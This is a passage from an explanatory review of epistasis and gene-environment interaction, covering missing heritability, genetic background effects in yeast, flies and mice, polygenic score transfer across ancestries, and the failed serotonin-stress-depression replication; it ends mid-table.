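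Whether interactions raise or lower the additive variance over time depends on their direction. If alleles that increase a trait strengthen each other's effects, those effects grow as selection makes the alleles more common, and the response to selection speeds up. If the alleles weaken each other's effects, the response slows down. Le Rouzic argues that geneticists can treat interactions as noise around the additive effects only if the interactions have no general direction. *Current Applications of Models of Genetic Effects with Interactions Across the Genome* describes work by Hansen and colleagues that found this direction to be a key influence on selection over many generations.

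In the monkeyflower experiment, Monnahan and Kelly found no strong overall direction to the interactions, as some strengthened the effects of alleles and others weakened them. But additive variance still differed more between simulated populations when the simulations included interactions. For days to flowering, including interactions raised the average additive variance from 0.11 to 0.62, although this trait also had the largest measurement errors. They infer that interactions will generally make additive variance change faster under selection, even when most of the genetic variance is additive at any one time.

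### Missing and phantom heritability

Human geneticists encountered a related problem, known as missing heritability. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial, 2022) describes two forms of it. Individually detected variants explain only a small part of the heritability of most complex traits, and heritability estimates from all measured SNPs together are also lower than estimates from twins. The review lists rare variants, large changes in DNA structure, and interactions of genes with each other or with the environment among the possible explanations.

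Interactions can create such a gap even when no variant is missing. One simple estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the identical and fraternal twin correlations. For the invented trait above, this gives 2 × (0.70 − 0.35) = 0.70, but the additive share is 0.40, and all genetic effects together account for only 0.60. The doubling counts interaction variance one and a half times, because identical twins share all of it and fraternal twins only a quarter.

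Suppose geneticists then found every variant and estimated every average effect perfectly. Their additive score would explain 40% of the trait's variance, and another 30% would seem to be missing, but no further variant could fill the gap. Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) called this kind of gap "phantom heritability" in *The mystery of missing heritability*. Hall and Ebert cite their paper for the suggestion that geneticists may have overestimated the contribution of additive variance.

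Phantom heritability can arise even when interactions produce only a third of the genetic variance, as in this example. But its size depends on how much interaction variance there is, which the twin correlations can't establish. A shared family environment can also hide that variance, as it does here.

Whole-genome sequencing can help separate these explanations because it records the rare variants that SNP studies miss. If including rare variants with additive effects raises the heritability estimate from DNA to match the estimate from families, there is little phantom heritability. If a gap remains, possible causes include interactions, errors caused by shared environments, and variants that are hard to sequence.

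Bloom and colleagues favour additive effects of unmeasured variants as the main explanation for missing heritability in humans. In their yeast cross, the detected loci accounted for about 92% of the additive variance, which suggests that additive effects are not hard to find in a large study of common alleles. This conclusion is less secure for humans, because human populations contain many more variants, at very unequal frequencies, and people have two copies of each chromosome.

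### Predicting traits with interactions

A model that allows interactions should predict better than an additive one if the interactions contribute enough variance and there are enough data to estimate them. Rijal, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models*, tested this on about 100,000 offspring of a cross between the same two types of yeast strain that Bloom and colleagues used. They used another team's measurements of how fast these offspring grew in 18 environments.

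Rijal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the growth of yeast strains from their genotypes at 1,164 loci. The network used attention, which lets the contribution of one locus depend on others. On the 15% of strains set aside for testing, it predicted growth much better than an additive model in a wide range of environments.

The neural network did only about as well as a simpler model with additive effects and pairwise interactions, which used loci that the earlier team had identified as likely causes. This suggests that pairwise interactions were enough to produce most of the improvement, although Rijal and colleagues expect the neural network to benefit from more data. The neural network's predictions also had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the additive model, so interactions mostly refined the additive predictions.

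The advantage of a flexible model over a linear one depends on the number of loci as well as the strength of the interactions. When Rijal and colleagues simulated traits with 100 causal loci and strong interactions among groups of four, the neural network predicted best. With 300 causal loci, it performed about as well as the linear models. More loci create more possible interactions, so each is harder to estimate from the same number of organisms.

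Interactions are harder to detect for human traits than in a yeast cross, because there are far more pairs of SNPs to test and most combinations of two rare alleles occur in very few people. Hill and colleagues expect researchers to have little power to detect an interaction unless it has a large effect and involves alleles at intermediate frequencies. An additive model can therefore outperform a model with interactions even when interactions exist, because the sample is too small to estimate them.

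A model that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong for a few people. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* (Mackay and Moore, 2014) describes a disease that occurs only in people with two copies of a risk allele at each of two loci. If both alleles have a frequency of 0.1, one person in 10,000 has all four copies. A model that includes the interaction correctly predicts that person's disease, while an additive score barely indicates the risk.

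Mackay and Moore state that most of the genetic variance is additive when the risk alleles are rare, but the formulas imply the opposite for this disease. If the two loci are independent and people mate at random, the additive share is only 0.4% when both risk alleles have a frequency of 0.1, and 85% when both have a frequency of 0.9. At the higher frequency, about two thirds of the population have the disease. Their point about individual prediction and their warning that an association may fail to replicate in a population with different allele frequencies don't depend on this error.

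This example is a poor model for most human traits. At a frequency of 0.1, and without other causes of the disease, the correlation would be 1 between identical twins and about 0.09 between fraternal twins. The ratio of these correlations is much larger than the two-to-one ratio that Hill and colleagues found on average.

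## Dependence on genetic background

A variant's genetic background is the rest of the genome. Background dependence occurs when the same variant has different effects in different backgrounds. This is functional epistasis between the variant and unspecified loci in its background.

Geneticists measure dependence on genetic background with the same double difference they use for two loci. Suppose a mutation lowers growth from 100 to 90 in one yeast strain and from 100 to 40 in another. The interaction between mutation and strain is (40 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −50. If the two strains differed at only one other locus, this would be an ordinary interaction coefficient. But two strains can differ at tens of thousands of positions, and any of these differences, alone or in combination, could be responsible.

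The −50 therefore shows that the mutation has at least one partner, but not which one or how many. It also doesn't predict the mutation's effect in a third strain. A researcher who knows that B is the only partner can predict that effect by checking that one locus.

### The same deletions in two yeast strains

Dowell, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Genotype to Phenotype*, compared the standard laboratory yeast S288c with another strain, Σ1278b. The two genomes differ about as much as those of two humans. The team deleted about 5,100 genes in Σ1278b, one at a time, and compared the results with the same deletions in S288c. They found 894 genes that both strains need to survive, 44 that only Σ1278b needs and 13 that only S288c needs. Of the 951 genes that at least one strain needs, 6% are essential in only one background.

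The team then chose 18 genes whose deletion kills Σ1278b but leaves S288c growing normally, and crossed the S288c deletion strains with normal Σ1278b. At each locus where the parents differ, a haploid offspring has an even chance of inheriting either parent's allele. If a single S288c allele were enough to keep a cell alive without the gene, half of the offspring with the deletion would survive. If the cell needed S288c alleles at two separate loci, a quarter would survive, and if either of two such alleles were enough, three quarters would.

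Survival in all 18 crosses suggested several modifiers, loci that change the effect of the mutation. Even the simplest cases, the genes *SKI7* and *BEM1*, seemed to involve at least two. Synthetic lethality between two genes therefore explains few, if any, of these differences.

Later work suggests that S288c and Σ1278b are unusually similar in which genes they need. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* (2022) describes a survey of 16 strains using transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome and can disrupt the genes they land in. If a strain needs a gene, cells with a disrupted copy die, so the surviving cells have few insertions there. On average, two strains differed in their need for 136 genes (range 62 to 258). Dowell and colleagues' lower figure of 57 may also reflect their different method.

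Estimates vary more widely for the share of genes essential in S288c that are dispensable in other strains. The transposon survey found 3.5%. *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast* (2026) describes a test of about 800 such genes in 18 natural strains, which found 39 (about 5%) to be dispensable. Parts and colleagues found 26% when they crossed S288c with 10 other strains, but they used versions of the genes that fail at high temperature instead of deleting them. Such versions may still work slightly, and in some backgrounds a little activity may be enough. The effect of background can therefore depend on how severely the mutation damages the gene.

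### Mild and severe mutations in flies

Chandler, Chari and colleagues (2017), in *How well do you know your mutation?*, studied how a mutation's severity relates to its dependence on genetic background. They took mild to severe mutations in two fruit fly genes for wing development, *scalloped* and *vestigial*. They repeatedly crossed the mutant flies to one of two standard strains, Samarkand or Oregon-R, until nearly all of the rest of the genome came from that strain. All of the moderate mutations and some of the mild ones affected the wing differently in the two strains, while the most severe ones had nearly the same effect in both.

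This pattern would arise if wing size depends on gene activity through an S-shaped curve like the one for protein stability. Mild and severe mutations would leave the fly on the flat parts of the curve, where a small shift due to the background hardly changes wing size, while moderate mutations would leave it on the steep part, where the same shift has a larger effect.

If the background only shifts flies along such a curve, the mutations should have the same order of severity in every strain. Chandler and colleagues found the same order in the two main strains and when they crossed the *scalloped* mutants to 16 others. But the curve can't be the whole explanation. More severe mutations reduced cell division in the developing wing, as expected, but differences in cell division did not always match the differences between strains. The effects of some of the yeast deletions also depend on background,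 even though each deletion removes a gene completely.

Genetic background can also change the result of a complementation test, which geneticists use to decide whether two recessive mutations are in the same gene. They breed an animal that carries one copy of each mutation. If it looks normal, the mutations complement each other, which usually means that they are in different genes. Chandler and colleagues found two mutations in the *scalloped* gene that complemented each other in Samarkand flies but not in Oregon-R flies. A geneticist who worked only with Samarkand flies could have assigned them to two genes.

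In another case, the effects of two *scalloped* mutations each depended little on the background when a fly carried only that mutation, but flies with one copy of each differed strongly between strains. Combinations of intermediate severity were generally the most sensitive to the background, as expected from the curve.

### Opposite effects in mice

Genetic background can reverse a gene's effect as well as change its size. Sittig, Carbonetto and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic background limits generalizability of genotype-phenotype relationships*, studied mice lacking one copy of either *Cacna1c* or *Tcf7l2*, two genes that genome-wide association studies have linked to psychiatric disorders. They crossed a common laboratory strain, C57BL/6J, with 30 other strains and tested the offspring's behaviour.

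Losing one copy of a gene often had a much larger effect in some crosses than in others, and in four cases it had opposite effects. For example, losing one copy of *Tcf7l2* made some mice startle more at a loud noise and others less. This is sign epistasis, so no increasing rescaling of the startle response can remove it. Sittig told BioWorld that differences in gut microbes were an unlikely explanation, because all the strains came from one vendor and lived together.

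All of these mice inherited half of their genome from C57BL/6J, so a recessive modifier from the other parent would have had no effect unless C57BL/6J also carried it. The inbred strains may therefore differ more than this experiment showed.

Abraham Palmer, the senior author, told BioWorld that there is "no such thing as saying this gene has this effect on this phenotype". That fits the startle results but is too strong as a general rule, because the order of the *scalloped* mutations in the flies was the same in all 18 backgrounds. A researcher who had studied one strain could have predicted that order in the others.

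### Eight founders in one yeast cross

Comparing strains shows that background matters, but a large cross can also show which loci are responsible and how much they contribute to variation. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) crossed eight yeast strains from different parts of the world over three rounds to mix their genomes. They measured the growth of 9,344 haploid offspring under ten conditions, such as rich medium, galactose in place of glucose, and cadmium. They found 349 associations between genomic regions and growth across the ten conditions. The regions associated with growth varied with the condition, which is a gene-environment interaction.

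Broad-sense heritability was 95% to 99%, so nearly all consistent differences in growth were genetic. Narrow-sense heritability ranged from 38% on rich medium to 76% on cadmium. More than half of the genetic variance on rich medium therefore seems non-additive. Cromie and colleagues suggest that interactions between loci contribute to this gap.

Their search for pairwise interactions only partly supports this. Significant interactions between chromosomes were common, but they explained a median of only 1.5% of the variance. Interactions that explained more than 5% occurred only on cadmium and galactose. Allowing the loci in their additive models to interact hardly improved predictions. Many weak interactions, or interactions among three or more loci, could still account for the gap.

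Part of the gap may come from how Cromie and colleagues estimated narrow-sense heritability rather than from interactions. They coded each marker as having two alleles, but a locus in this cross can have up to eight founder versions. For example, in two of the founders, different mutations break *GAL3*, a gene that controls the use of galactose. Suppose that all eight versions are equally common, and that growth is 0 with either broken version and 1 with any of the other six. A marker that picks out only one of the broken versions explains 3/7 (43%) of the variance at this locus. The other 57% would look non-additive even if *GAL3* interacted with nothing.

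Other markers near the locus could recover the rest. Cromie and colleagues fitted thousands of markers together, so the size of the loss in their estimates is unknown. But for 36 of the 349 associations, two values could not adequately describe the effects of the founder versions. They regard 36 as the minimum number of associations that reflect several variants at one locus. The gap is better treated as an approximate upper limit on interaction variance than as an estimate of it.

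### Alleles that divide a population into groups

The strongest interactions in the cross are easier to interpret because geneticists know the galactose pathway well. The protein Gal4 switches on the genes that yeast needs to use galactose, Gal80 blocks Gal4, and Gal3 stops Gal80 from doing so. Cells without a working Gal3 therefore grow poorly on galactose. Differences at *GAL3* alone explained 42% of the variance in growth.

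In some strains, however, *GAL3* made no difference. These strains had inherited three neighbouring genes, *GAL1*, *GAL7* and *GAL10*, from the South African founder, whose ancestors had acquired them from another yeast species. Gal3, Gal80 and Gal4 do not seem to control these foreign genes, so the genes are active whether or not Gal3 works.

This founder also has foreign versions of two other loci, *GAL2* and *PGM1*. Strains with the foreign versions of the cluster, *GAL2* and *PGM1* grew better than strains with only native versions. Strains with the foreign cluster and foreign *GAL2* but native *PGM1* grew worse, probably because a toxic intermediate built up. Including *GAL3*, four loci interact.

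Another team had already found the interaction among the three loci with foreign versions, but could not have found its dependence on *GAL3*. Their crosses included a founder with the foreign cluster and one with a broken *GAL3*, but each offspring descended from only two founders, and no cross paired those two. An experiment can detect background dependence only if the interacting variants occur together in some of its strains.

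*GAL3* and the cluster divide the population into three groups. Cromie and colleagues fitted one additive model to all strains and a separate one to each group. The table gives the change in unexplained variance compared with simply predicting the group's average:

| Group | Share of strains | One model for all strains | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native cluster, working *GAL3* | 69% | −31% | −32% |
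| Native cluster, broken *GAL3* | 22% | −6% | −27% |
| Foreign cluster | 9% | +28% | −40% |

The common model works almost perfectly for the largest group, which has the most influence on the fit. In the smallest group, it is worse than predicting the average for every strain.

The loci that matter also differ between the groups. Among strains with the native cluster, variation at *GAL80* has a detectable effect only when *GAL3* is broken, since a working Gal3 keeps Gal80 from acting. Variation at *GAL2*, which makes the protein that brings galactose into the cell, has a detectable effect only when *GAL3* works. The groups share the same variation across the rest of the genome, so ancestry can't explain these differences.

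Growth on cadmium varies in a similar way. A founder from the United States has a foreign version of *PCA1*, which encodes a pump that removes cadmium from the cell. Differences at *PCA1* explained 72% of the variance. Strains with the foreign version grew much the same with or without cadmium, and the same loci affected their growth in both conditions. In strains with less effective versions, growth on cadmium depended on other genes, including some that help cells deal with the metal. A version with an intermediate effect produced a mix of the two patterns. These results suggest that genes for general growth matter only once cadmium no longer limits the cell.

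Cromie and colleagues call this "allele-dependent stratification" and acknowledge that it is equivalent to one locus interacting with many others. Describing it as a few groups is simpler than listing every interacting pair. It is less clear how common such groups are, because both examples involve genes from another species, and no pairwise interaction explained more than 5% of the variance in the other eight conditions.

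### Polygenic scores across ancestries

Researchers can't put the same variant into chosen human genomes, but they can compare its effect between groups with different ancestry. Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, built polygenic scores for 53 traits from 343,047 white British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them in people from other regions. The scores became less accurate with genetic distance from the British group, and explained less than half as much variance in people of mainly West African ancestry.

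This loss of accuracy can occur even if variants have the same effects in people with different ancestry. Most SNPs in a score don't affect the trait. They predict it because they are in linkage disequilibrium with a variant that does, and this association can differ between populations.

Suppose that variant C adds 1 to a trait in everyone who carries it, and that a researcher has measured only a nearby SNP with the alleles T and t, which does nothing. The apparent effect of T is the share of T chromosomes that carry C minus the share of t chromosomes that do:

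| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T chromosomes that carry C | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| t chromosomes that carry C | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Apparent effect of T | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Effect of C | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The apparent effect of T shrinks fourfold and then reverses, although C does the same thing everywhere.

Linkage disequilibrium can also create a false interaction within one population. If allele C affects a trait and occurs on every chromosome with both A and B and on no others, the trait will seem to depend on the combination of A and B, even though neither affects it.

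Comparisons of SNP effects between populations therefore tend to understate how similar the underlying effects are. In *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* (2025), only 64% of selected SNPs had estimated effects in the same direction in African and European populations, and 71% did in East Asian and European populations. Chance alone would give 50%. Estimation error probably also contributes to the mismatches in direction.

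Marigorta and Navarro (2013), in *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, found that most associations for 28 diseases had replicated in people of European and East Asian ancestry, but far fewer had in people of African ancestry. Linkage disequilibrium tends to extend over shorter distances in African populations, so a SNP chosen in Europeans is often a poorer marker of the causal variant there. Smaller studies of African populations could also have reduced the number that replicated.

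### Are the underlying effects the same?

People with recent African and European ancestors help researchers separate the two explanations, because their chromosomes contain segments from both. One approach compares a variant's effect on African segments with its effect on European segments. For height, Hou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that these effects had a correlation of 0.94, according to Aw, Mandla and colleagues (2025) in *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions*. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* (2026) used the same measure in 97 people with Latin American and European segments and also reported shared effects on gene activity.

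Such comparisons can detect interactions with nearby variants on the same segment, but reveal little about interactions with the rest of the genome. Aw and colleagues show this with a model in which a variant's effect in each person depends on that person's overall share of African ancestry. For example, the effect might fall steadily from 1 in someone with only European ancestry to 0.5 in someone with only African ancestry. People with an African segment at the locus might have 80% African ancestry on average, and people with a European segment 70%. The average effects would then be 0.60 and 0.65, which are nearly equal even though an individual's effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

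Hu and colleagues tested how well polygenic scores derived from British people worked on the European segments of the genomes of 8,003 people with mixed African and European ancestry. Linkage disequilibrium on those segments should resemble that in the British sample, but the rest of the genome is partly African. If effects were generally weaker in that background, a given difference in score would correspond to a smaller trait difference than in British people. For 47 of the 53 traits, the effects were highly similar, with an estimated correlation of 0.98 ± 0.07. Hu and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes, or between genes and environment, are not a major reason why scores for these traits transfer poorly between ancestry groups in the United Kingdom.

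This is good evidence that common variants have similar effects on average. But the method averages over all the variants in a score, so differences that raise some effects and lower others would largely cancel out. All participants lived in one country, so the result may not hold where environments differ more.

Similar average effects across human populations are also compatible with the strong background dependence in yeast and mice. If allele A interacts with allele B at a second locus, A's average effect differs between two populations by *ε* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂), where *ε* is the interaction coefficient and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the frequencies of B in the two populations. Two inbred strains that differ at the second locus have B frequencies of 0 and 1, so A's effect differs by the full *ε*. If B has a frequency of 0.4 in one human population and 0.5 in another, A's average effect differs by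 only a tenth of *ε*, although A's effect still differs by the full *ε* between individuals with and without B. With many modifiers, some of these small differences will also cancel out.

### Rare variants with large effects

People who inherit the same harmful rare variant often differ in whether they become ill. One possible reason is that they differ in polygenic background, the combined effect of their common variants. This can make the risk from a rare variant vary greatly between people even if the underlying effects are additive.

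Suppose that a person becomes ill if their liability, an unobserved total of all causes, is above 2.5. The rare variant adds 2 to liability, the polygenic background adds between −1 and +1, and all other causes add a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The risks are then:

| Polygenic background | Risk without the rare variant | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
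| −1 | 0.02% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| +1 | 6.7% | 69.1% |

The variant raises risk by about 7 percentage points in people with a low polygenic background and by about 62 in people with a high one. A doctor who advises a carrier needs to know this, but the difference is not evidence that the rare variant changes the effect of any common variant, because every effect is the same in everyone on the liability scale.

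Cromie and colleagues suggest a stronger form of dependence, in which the rare variant changes which other variants matter, as *GAL3* does in yeast. They hypothesize that this may also happen with variants that disable *CFTR*, which cause cystic fibrosis, and variants that disable *PCSK9*, which lower cholesterol and protect against heart disease. Researchers could test this by estimating the effects of common variants separately in carriers and non-carriers and comparing them on the liability scale, where they should be the same under the additive model.

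## Dependence on environment

The effect of a gene variant can depend on the environment, just as it can depend on other genes. Geneticists call this a gene-environment interaction. "Environment" here means anything other than the organism's own DNA, such as diet, temperature, stress or the laboratory where an animal lives. The interaction coefficient is defined as it is for two loci, except that an environment replaces the second locus, so it is the effect of a variant in one environment minus its effect in another.

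### Norms of reaction

A norm of reaction is the curve of trait values that one genotype produces across environments. If a wheat variety yields more in richer soil, its curve slopes upward, and biologists call the variety plastic. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* (Saltz, Bell and colleagues, 2018) defines gene-environment interaction as genetic variation in this plasticity, so it occurs only when the curves of different genotypes have different slopes.

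Suppose that a breeder grows two wheat varieties, X and Y, in poor and rich soil. In the first of three invented cases, the lines are parallel:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 14 |
| **Y** | 12 | 16 |

Y yields 2 more than X in both soils, and rich soil adds 4 to both varieties, so the interaction coefficient is 0.

In the second case, the lines diverge:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
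|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 14 |
| **Y** | 12 | 20 |

Variety Y leads by 2 in poor soil and by 6 in rich soil. It is better in both, but the size of its advantage depends on the soil.

In the third case, the lines cross:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 12 | 14 |
| **Y** | 10 | 16 |

X is better by 2 in poor soil and Y is better by 2 in rich soil. The interaction coefficient is 4, the same as for the diverging lines, but the ranking of the genotypes changes with the soil only when the lines cross. The ranking by average yield also depends on how common each soil is. Both varieties average 13 if the two soils are equally common. X has the higher average if three quarters of the fields are poor (12.5 against 11.5), and Y does if three quarters are rich (14.5 against 13.5). With diverging lines, Y has the higher average whatever the mix of fields.

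Diverging lines correspond to magnitude epistasis and crossing lines to sign epistasis, so an increasing rescaling of yield can remove divergence but not crossing. The better environment can also depend on the genotype, even when the same genotype is better in every environment. If rich soil lowered X's yield from 10 to 8 and raised Y's from 12 to 16, Y would yield more than X in both soils, but X would do better in poor soil.

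Whether the lines cross also depends on the range of environments they cover. If the diverging lines are straight and the breeder tries a soil that is poorer by the same amount again, X yields 6 and Y yields 4. A ranking that holds in every environment tested may therefore reverse just outside the tested range.

### A disease that needs a genotype and a diet

Phenylketonuria is a disease in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein-rich food. People with the disease have inherited two damaged copies of the gene for the enzyme that converts phenylalanine into tyrosine, another amino acid. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in their blood and damages the developing brain. A diet very low in phenylalanine, begun soon after birth, prevents most of the damage. People with a working copy of the gene can eat an ordinary diet without harm.

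If brain damage is scored as 1 and its absence as 0, only one combination has the value 1:

| | Low-phenylalanine diet | Ordinary diet |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one working copy** | 0 | 0 |
| **No working copy** | 0 | 1 |

This is a simplification, since some damaged copies of the gene still make a little working enzyme. The simplified case has the same table as the trait that needs both A and B, so there is again no single way to divide the outcome between the two causes. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a general argument of this kind against apportioning causes.

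A researcher can still divide up the variance in a population. Let *p* be the share of people without a working copy and *q* the share who eat an ordinary diet, and suppose that diet is independent of genotype. The formulas for two loci then apply, with diet as the second locus:

| Population | Due to genotype | Due to diet | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 10,000 has no working copy, and everyone eats an ordinary diet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
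| 1 person in 10,000 has no working copy, and half eat an ordinary diet | 50% | 0.005% | 50% |
| Nobody has a working copy, and half eat an ordinary diet | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first population resembles most countries before doctors knew of the low-phenylalanine diet, and the third resembles a clinic for the disease. The biochemistry is the same in all three. In the second population, diet accounts for almost none of the variance, although no one would be ill if everyone followed the low-phenylalanine diet.

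The assumption that diet and genotype are independent fails in countries that screen newborns for the disease, because doctors there prescribe the diet to the children who need it. This is a gene-environment correlation, in which people with certain genotypes are more likely to encounter certain environments. It complicates the analysis in the same way as linkage disequilibrium between two loci. If screening worked perfectly, nobody would be ill, and there would be no variance in illness to divide.

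The lines in this example never cross, because the damaged genotype never does better than the working one. If they crossed, no single ranking of the genotypes would hold in every environment. But the lines only need to diverge for the genotype's share in the outcome to vary with the environment.

### Interaction in populations and in development

The phenylketonuria table and the variance shares concern different questions. In *Biometric and Developmental Gene-Environment Interaction*, the philosopher of science James Tabery (2007) traces this difference to two concepts of interaction that he argues have existed since research on the subject began. Fisher introduced the biometric concept while trying to divide the variation in a population between nature and nurture. The British biologist Lancelot Hogben introduced the developmental concept, which concerns how a genotype and an environment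 together produce a trait in an individual. Tabery describes much of the later history as separate legacies of the two concepts, with sometimes bitter disputes between their users.

As Tabery points out in his dissertation, *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (2007), the question of why some people become depressed and others don't combines two questions: what causes depression to develop in a person, and what causes people to differ. In a review of Tabery's later book, Moore (2015) agrees that the two approaches to these questions, which Tabery calls "mechanism-elucidation" and "variation-partitioning", help to explain why the nature-nurture debate has lasted so long.

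The distinction between statistical and functional epistasis also applies here. Interaction variance depends on the frequencies of genotypes and environments, so it is 0 when everyone eats an ordinary diet. A researcher who partitions variance in that population correctly reports no interaction, even though a biochemist who compares diets correctly reports that the effect of the genotype depends entirely on what the child eats.

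### The same mice in three laboratories

An experimenter who finds one strain of mouse bolder than another usually assumes that the result would hold in other laboratories. Lighting, noise and handling may differ between laboratories, but it is easy to assume that these differences shift all strains by the same amount. The University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, a page on the work of Douglas Wahlsten, says that researchers sometimes take this on faith. They are assuming that the strains' norms of reaction are parallel lines.

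For *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested the same eight mouse strains, one of them a knockout, on the same six behaviours in three laboratories at the same time. The laboratories used the same apparatus and protocols and matched many other features of the mice's surroundings.

The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours across the laboratories, so genotype had a substantial effect despite local conditions. But results also differed systematically between laboratories, and on some tests the size of the difference between strains depended on where the mice were tested. This happened even though the laboratories had made far more effort to standardize than is normal.

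Nobody knows which features of the laboratories were responsible. Crabbe said in a later lecture, recorded in the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004), that interactions occur even when researchers can't identify the environmental source. "Laboratory" stands for a bundle of unspecified conditions, much as a strain name stands for a whole genetic background, so researchers can't use a strain-by-laboratory interaction to predict results in a fourth laboratory.

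The interactions between strain and environment were real but mostly smaller than the differences between strains. MacKay and Anholt (2007) describe a follow-up by Wahlsten and colleagues in which strain differences held up across locations and over many decades. Interactions were pervasive there too, averaging 17% of the size of the main effects for locomotor activity and 18% for alcohol preference.

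The difference between two genotypes can change direction from one environment to another. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* compared two common mouse strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2, in several European laboratories. One measure was how often a mouse stretched its body forward while exploring a raised, ring-shaped maze. DBA/2 mice did this more than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen and less in Munich, and there was no difference in Münster, Zürich or Utrecht. DBA/2 mice also explored a new object for longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen but for less time in Zürich. For most measures, however, the laboratory affected the size of the difference and not its direction.

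### Serotonin, stress and depression

Researchers can test every laboratory strain in the same set of environments but cannot do this with people, so claims about gene-environment interactions in humans rest on observation. Such claims easily go wrong, as the best-known one shows.

In *Influence of life stress on depression* (2003), Caspi, Sugden and colleagues proposed that a genetic variant affects how likely people are to become depressed after stressful events. They studied 847 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. The variant lies next to the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that takes the signalling chemical serotonin back into brain cells. Its short allele makes the gene less active than its long allele does. The team counted stressful events, such as losing a job or a home, between the ages of 21 and 26, and assessed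 depression at 26.

The variant had no clear effect by itself. But stressful events predicted depressive symptoms more strongly in people with at least one short allele than in people with two long ones (*P* = 0.02). Among people who had experienced four or more such events, 33% of those with a short allele became depressed, compared with 17% of the others.

The study was careful by the standards of its time. For example, people prone to depression might bring stressful events on themselves, which would make the events partly a marker of other genes. To test this, the team checked whether events after age 21 also "predicted" depression at 18 or 21 in carriers of the short allele, and they did not. The paper was among the most influential in psychiatric genetics, with more than 8,000 citations by July 2018.

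The weak point was the sample, which included only 29 people with two long alleles and four or more stressful events. The 17% figure therefore represents about five people. Four more cases in that group would have raised it to 31% and removed nearly all of the contrast.

Estimating an interaction takes a larger sample than estimating a single effect. Suppose a researcher divides *N* people evenly into four groups by genotype and environment, and that the trait has variance *σ*² within each group. The average effect of the genotype is a difference between two halves of the sample, so its estimate has a variance of 4*σ*²/*N*. The interaction is the difference between the genotype's effects in the two environments. Each of those effects is a difference between two quarters of the sample, so the estimate of the interaction has a variance of 16*σ*²/*N*. Estimating the interaction as precisely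 as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many if it is half as large.

Few studies had samples that large. A review of 103 psychiatric studies published from 2000 to 2009 on interactions between candidate genes and environments found a median sample of 345 people. Among first reports of an interaction, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate an earlier one. This gap would be expected if journals mostly published positive first reports, many of them due to chance.

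Border and colleagues tested the claims in far larger samples in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They identified 18 candidate genes that researchers had chosen for their presumed role in depression and examined in at least ten published studies each. In preregistered analyses, they tested the most-studied variant in 16 of these genes for additive and multiplicative interactions with measures of childhood trauma, adult trauma, recent trauma, stress-related depression and local deprivation.

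Border and colleagues found no interaction that passed their threshold, which they had set leniently. Childhood trauma raised the odds of having been depressed by a factor of about 1.66, so the data could reveal effects of the environment. The interaction between childhood trauma and the serotonin transporter variant changed the odds by a factor of 0.99, indistinguishable from no effect (*P* = 0.91). Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the lack of interactions, because in simulations where coin tosses replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records, Border and colleagues could still detect effects of the size that small studies can find.

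Their measures of trauma differed from the Dunedin list of life events. But a separate preregistered analysis of 38,802 people tested stressful events and the serotonin transporter variant directly, and it did not support the original finding either. Other variants might still interact with stress in depression, but these results show that a plausible mechanism and a significant result in one sample are poor evidence for a particular interaction. The same caution applies to claims of epistasis between human genes, because those studies also have too few people with each combination of genotypes.

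von Stumm and d’Apice (2021), in *From Genome-Wide to Environment-Wide*, conclude that gene-environment interactions in psychology still await a reliable demonstration, although gene-environment correlations are common. They consider the sorting of people into environments a greater obstacle than sample size.

### Searching for interactions in biobanks

Biobanks, which hold DNA and health records for very large numbers of volunteers, let geneticists search for gene-environment interactions without choosing a gene in advance. One method starts by looking for variants that affect the variance of a trait, which requires no environmental measurements. This works because if a variant raises a trait in some environments and not in others, the trait varies more among its carriers than among other people.

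*Variance-quantitative trait loci enable systematic discovery of gene-environment interactions* applied this to 20 substances in the blood of 350,016 people in the UK Biobank and found 182 pairs of a locus and a substance. Of these, 44% reappeared in a much smaller American study, at a threshold that 5% would pass by chance alone. The team then tested the pairs against 2,380 exposures and found 847 interactions, 132 of them independent. In one, the relation between drinking and signs of liver stress depended on a person's genotype at *ADH1B*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. This kind of claim is more convincing than the serotonin one because the search was systematic and the gene's enzyme acts directly on the exposure.

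Most variants have effects too small to study in this way, so other researchers look at the genome as a whole. An environment can then do two rather different things. It can change the effects of variants relative to one another, or it can multiply all of them by the same factor. The difference is easy to see with two alleles, A and B:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2, all effects × 1.5 | Environment 2, effects reshuffled |
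|---|---|---|---|
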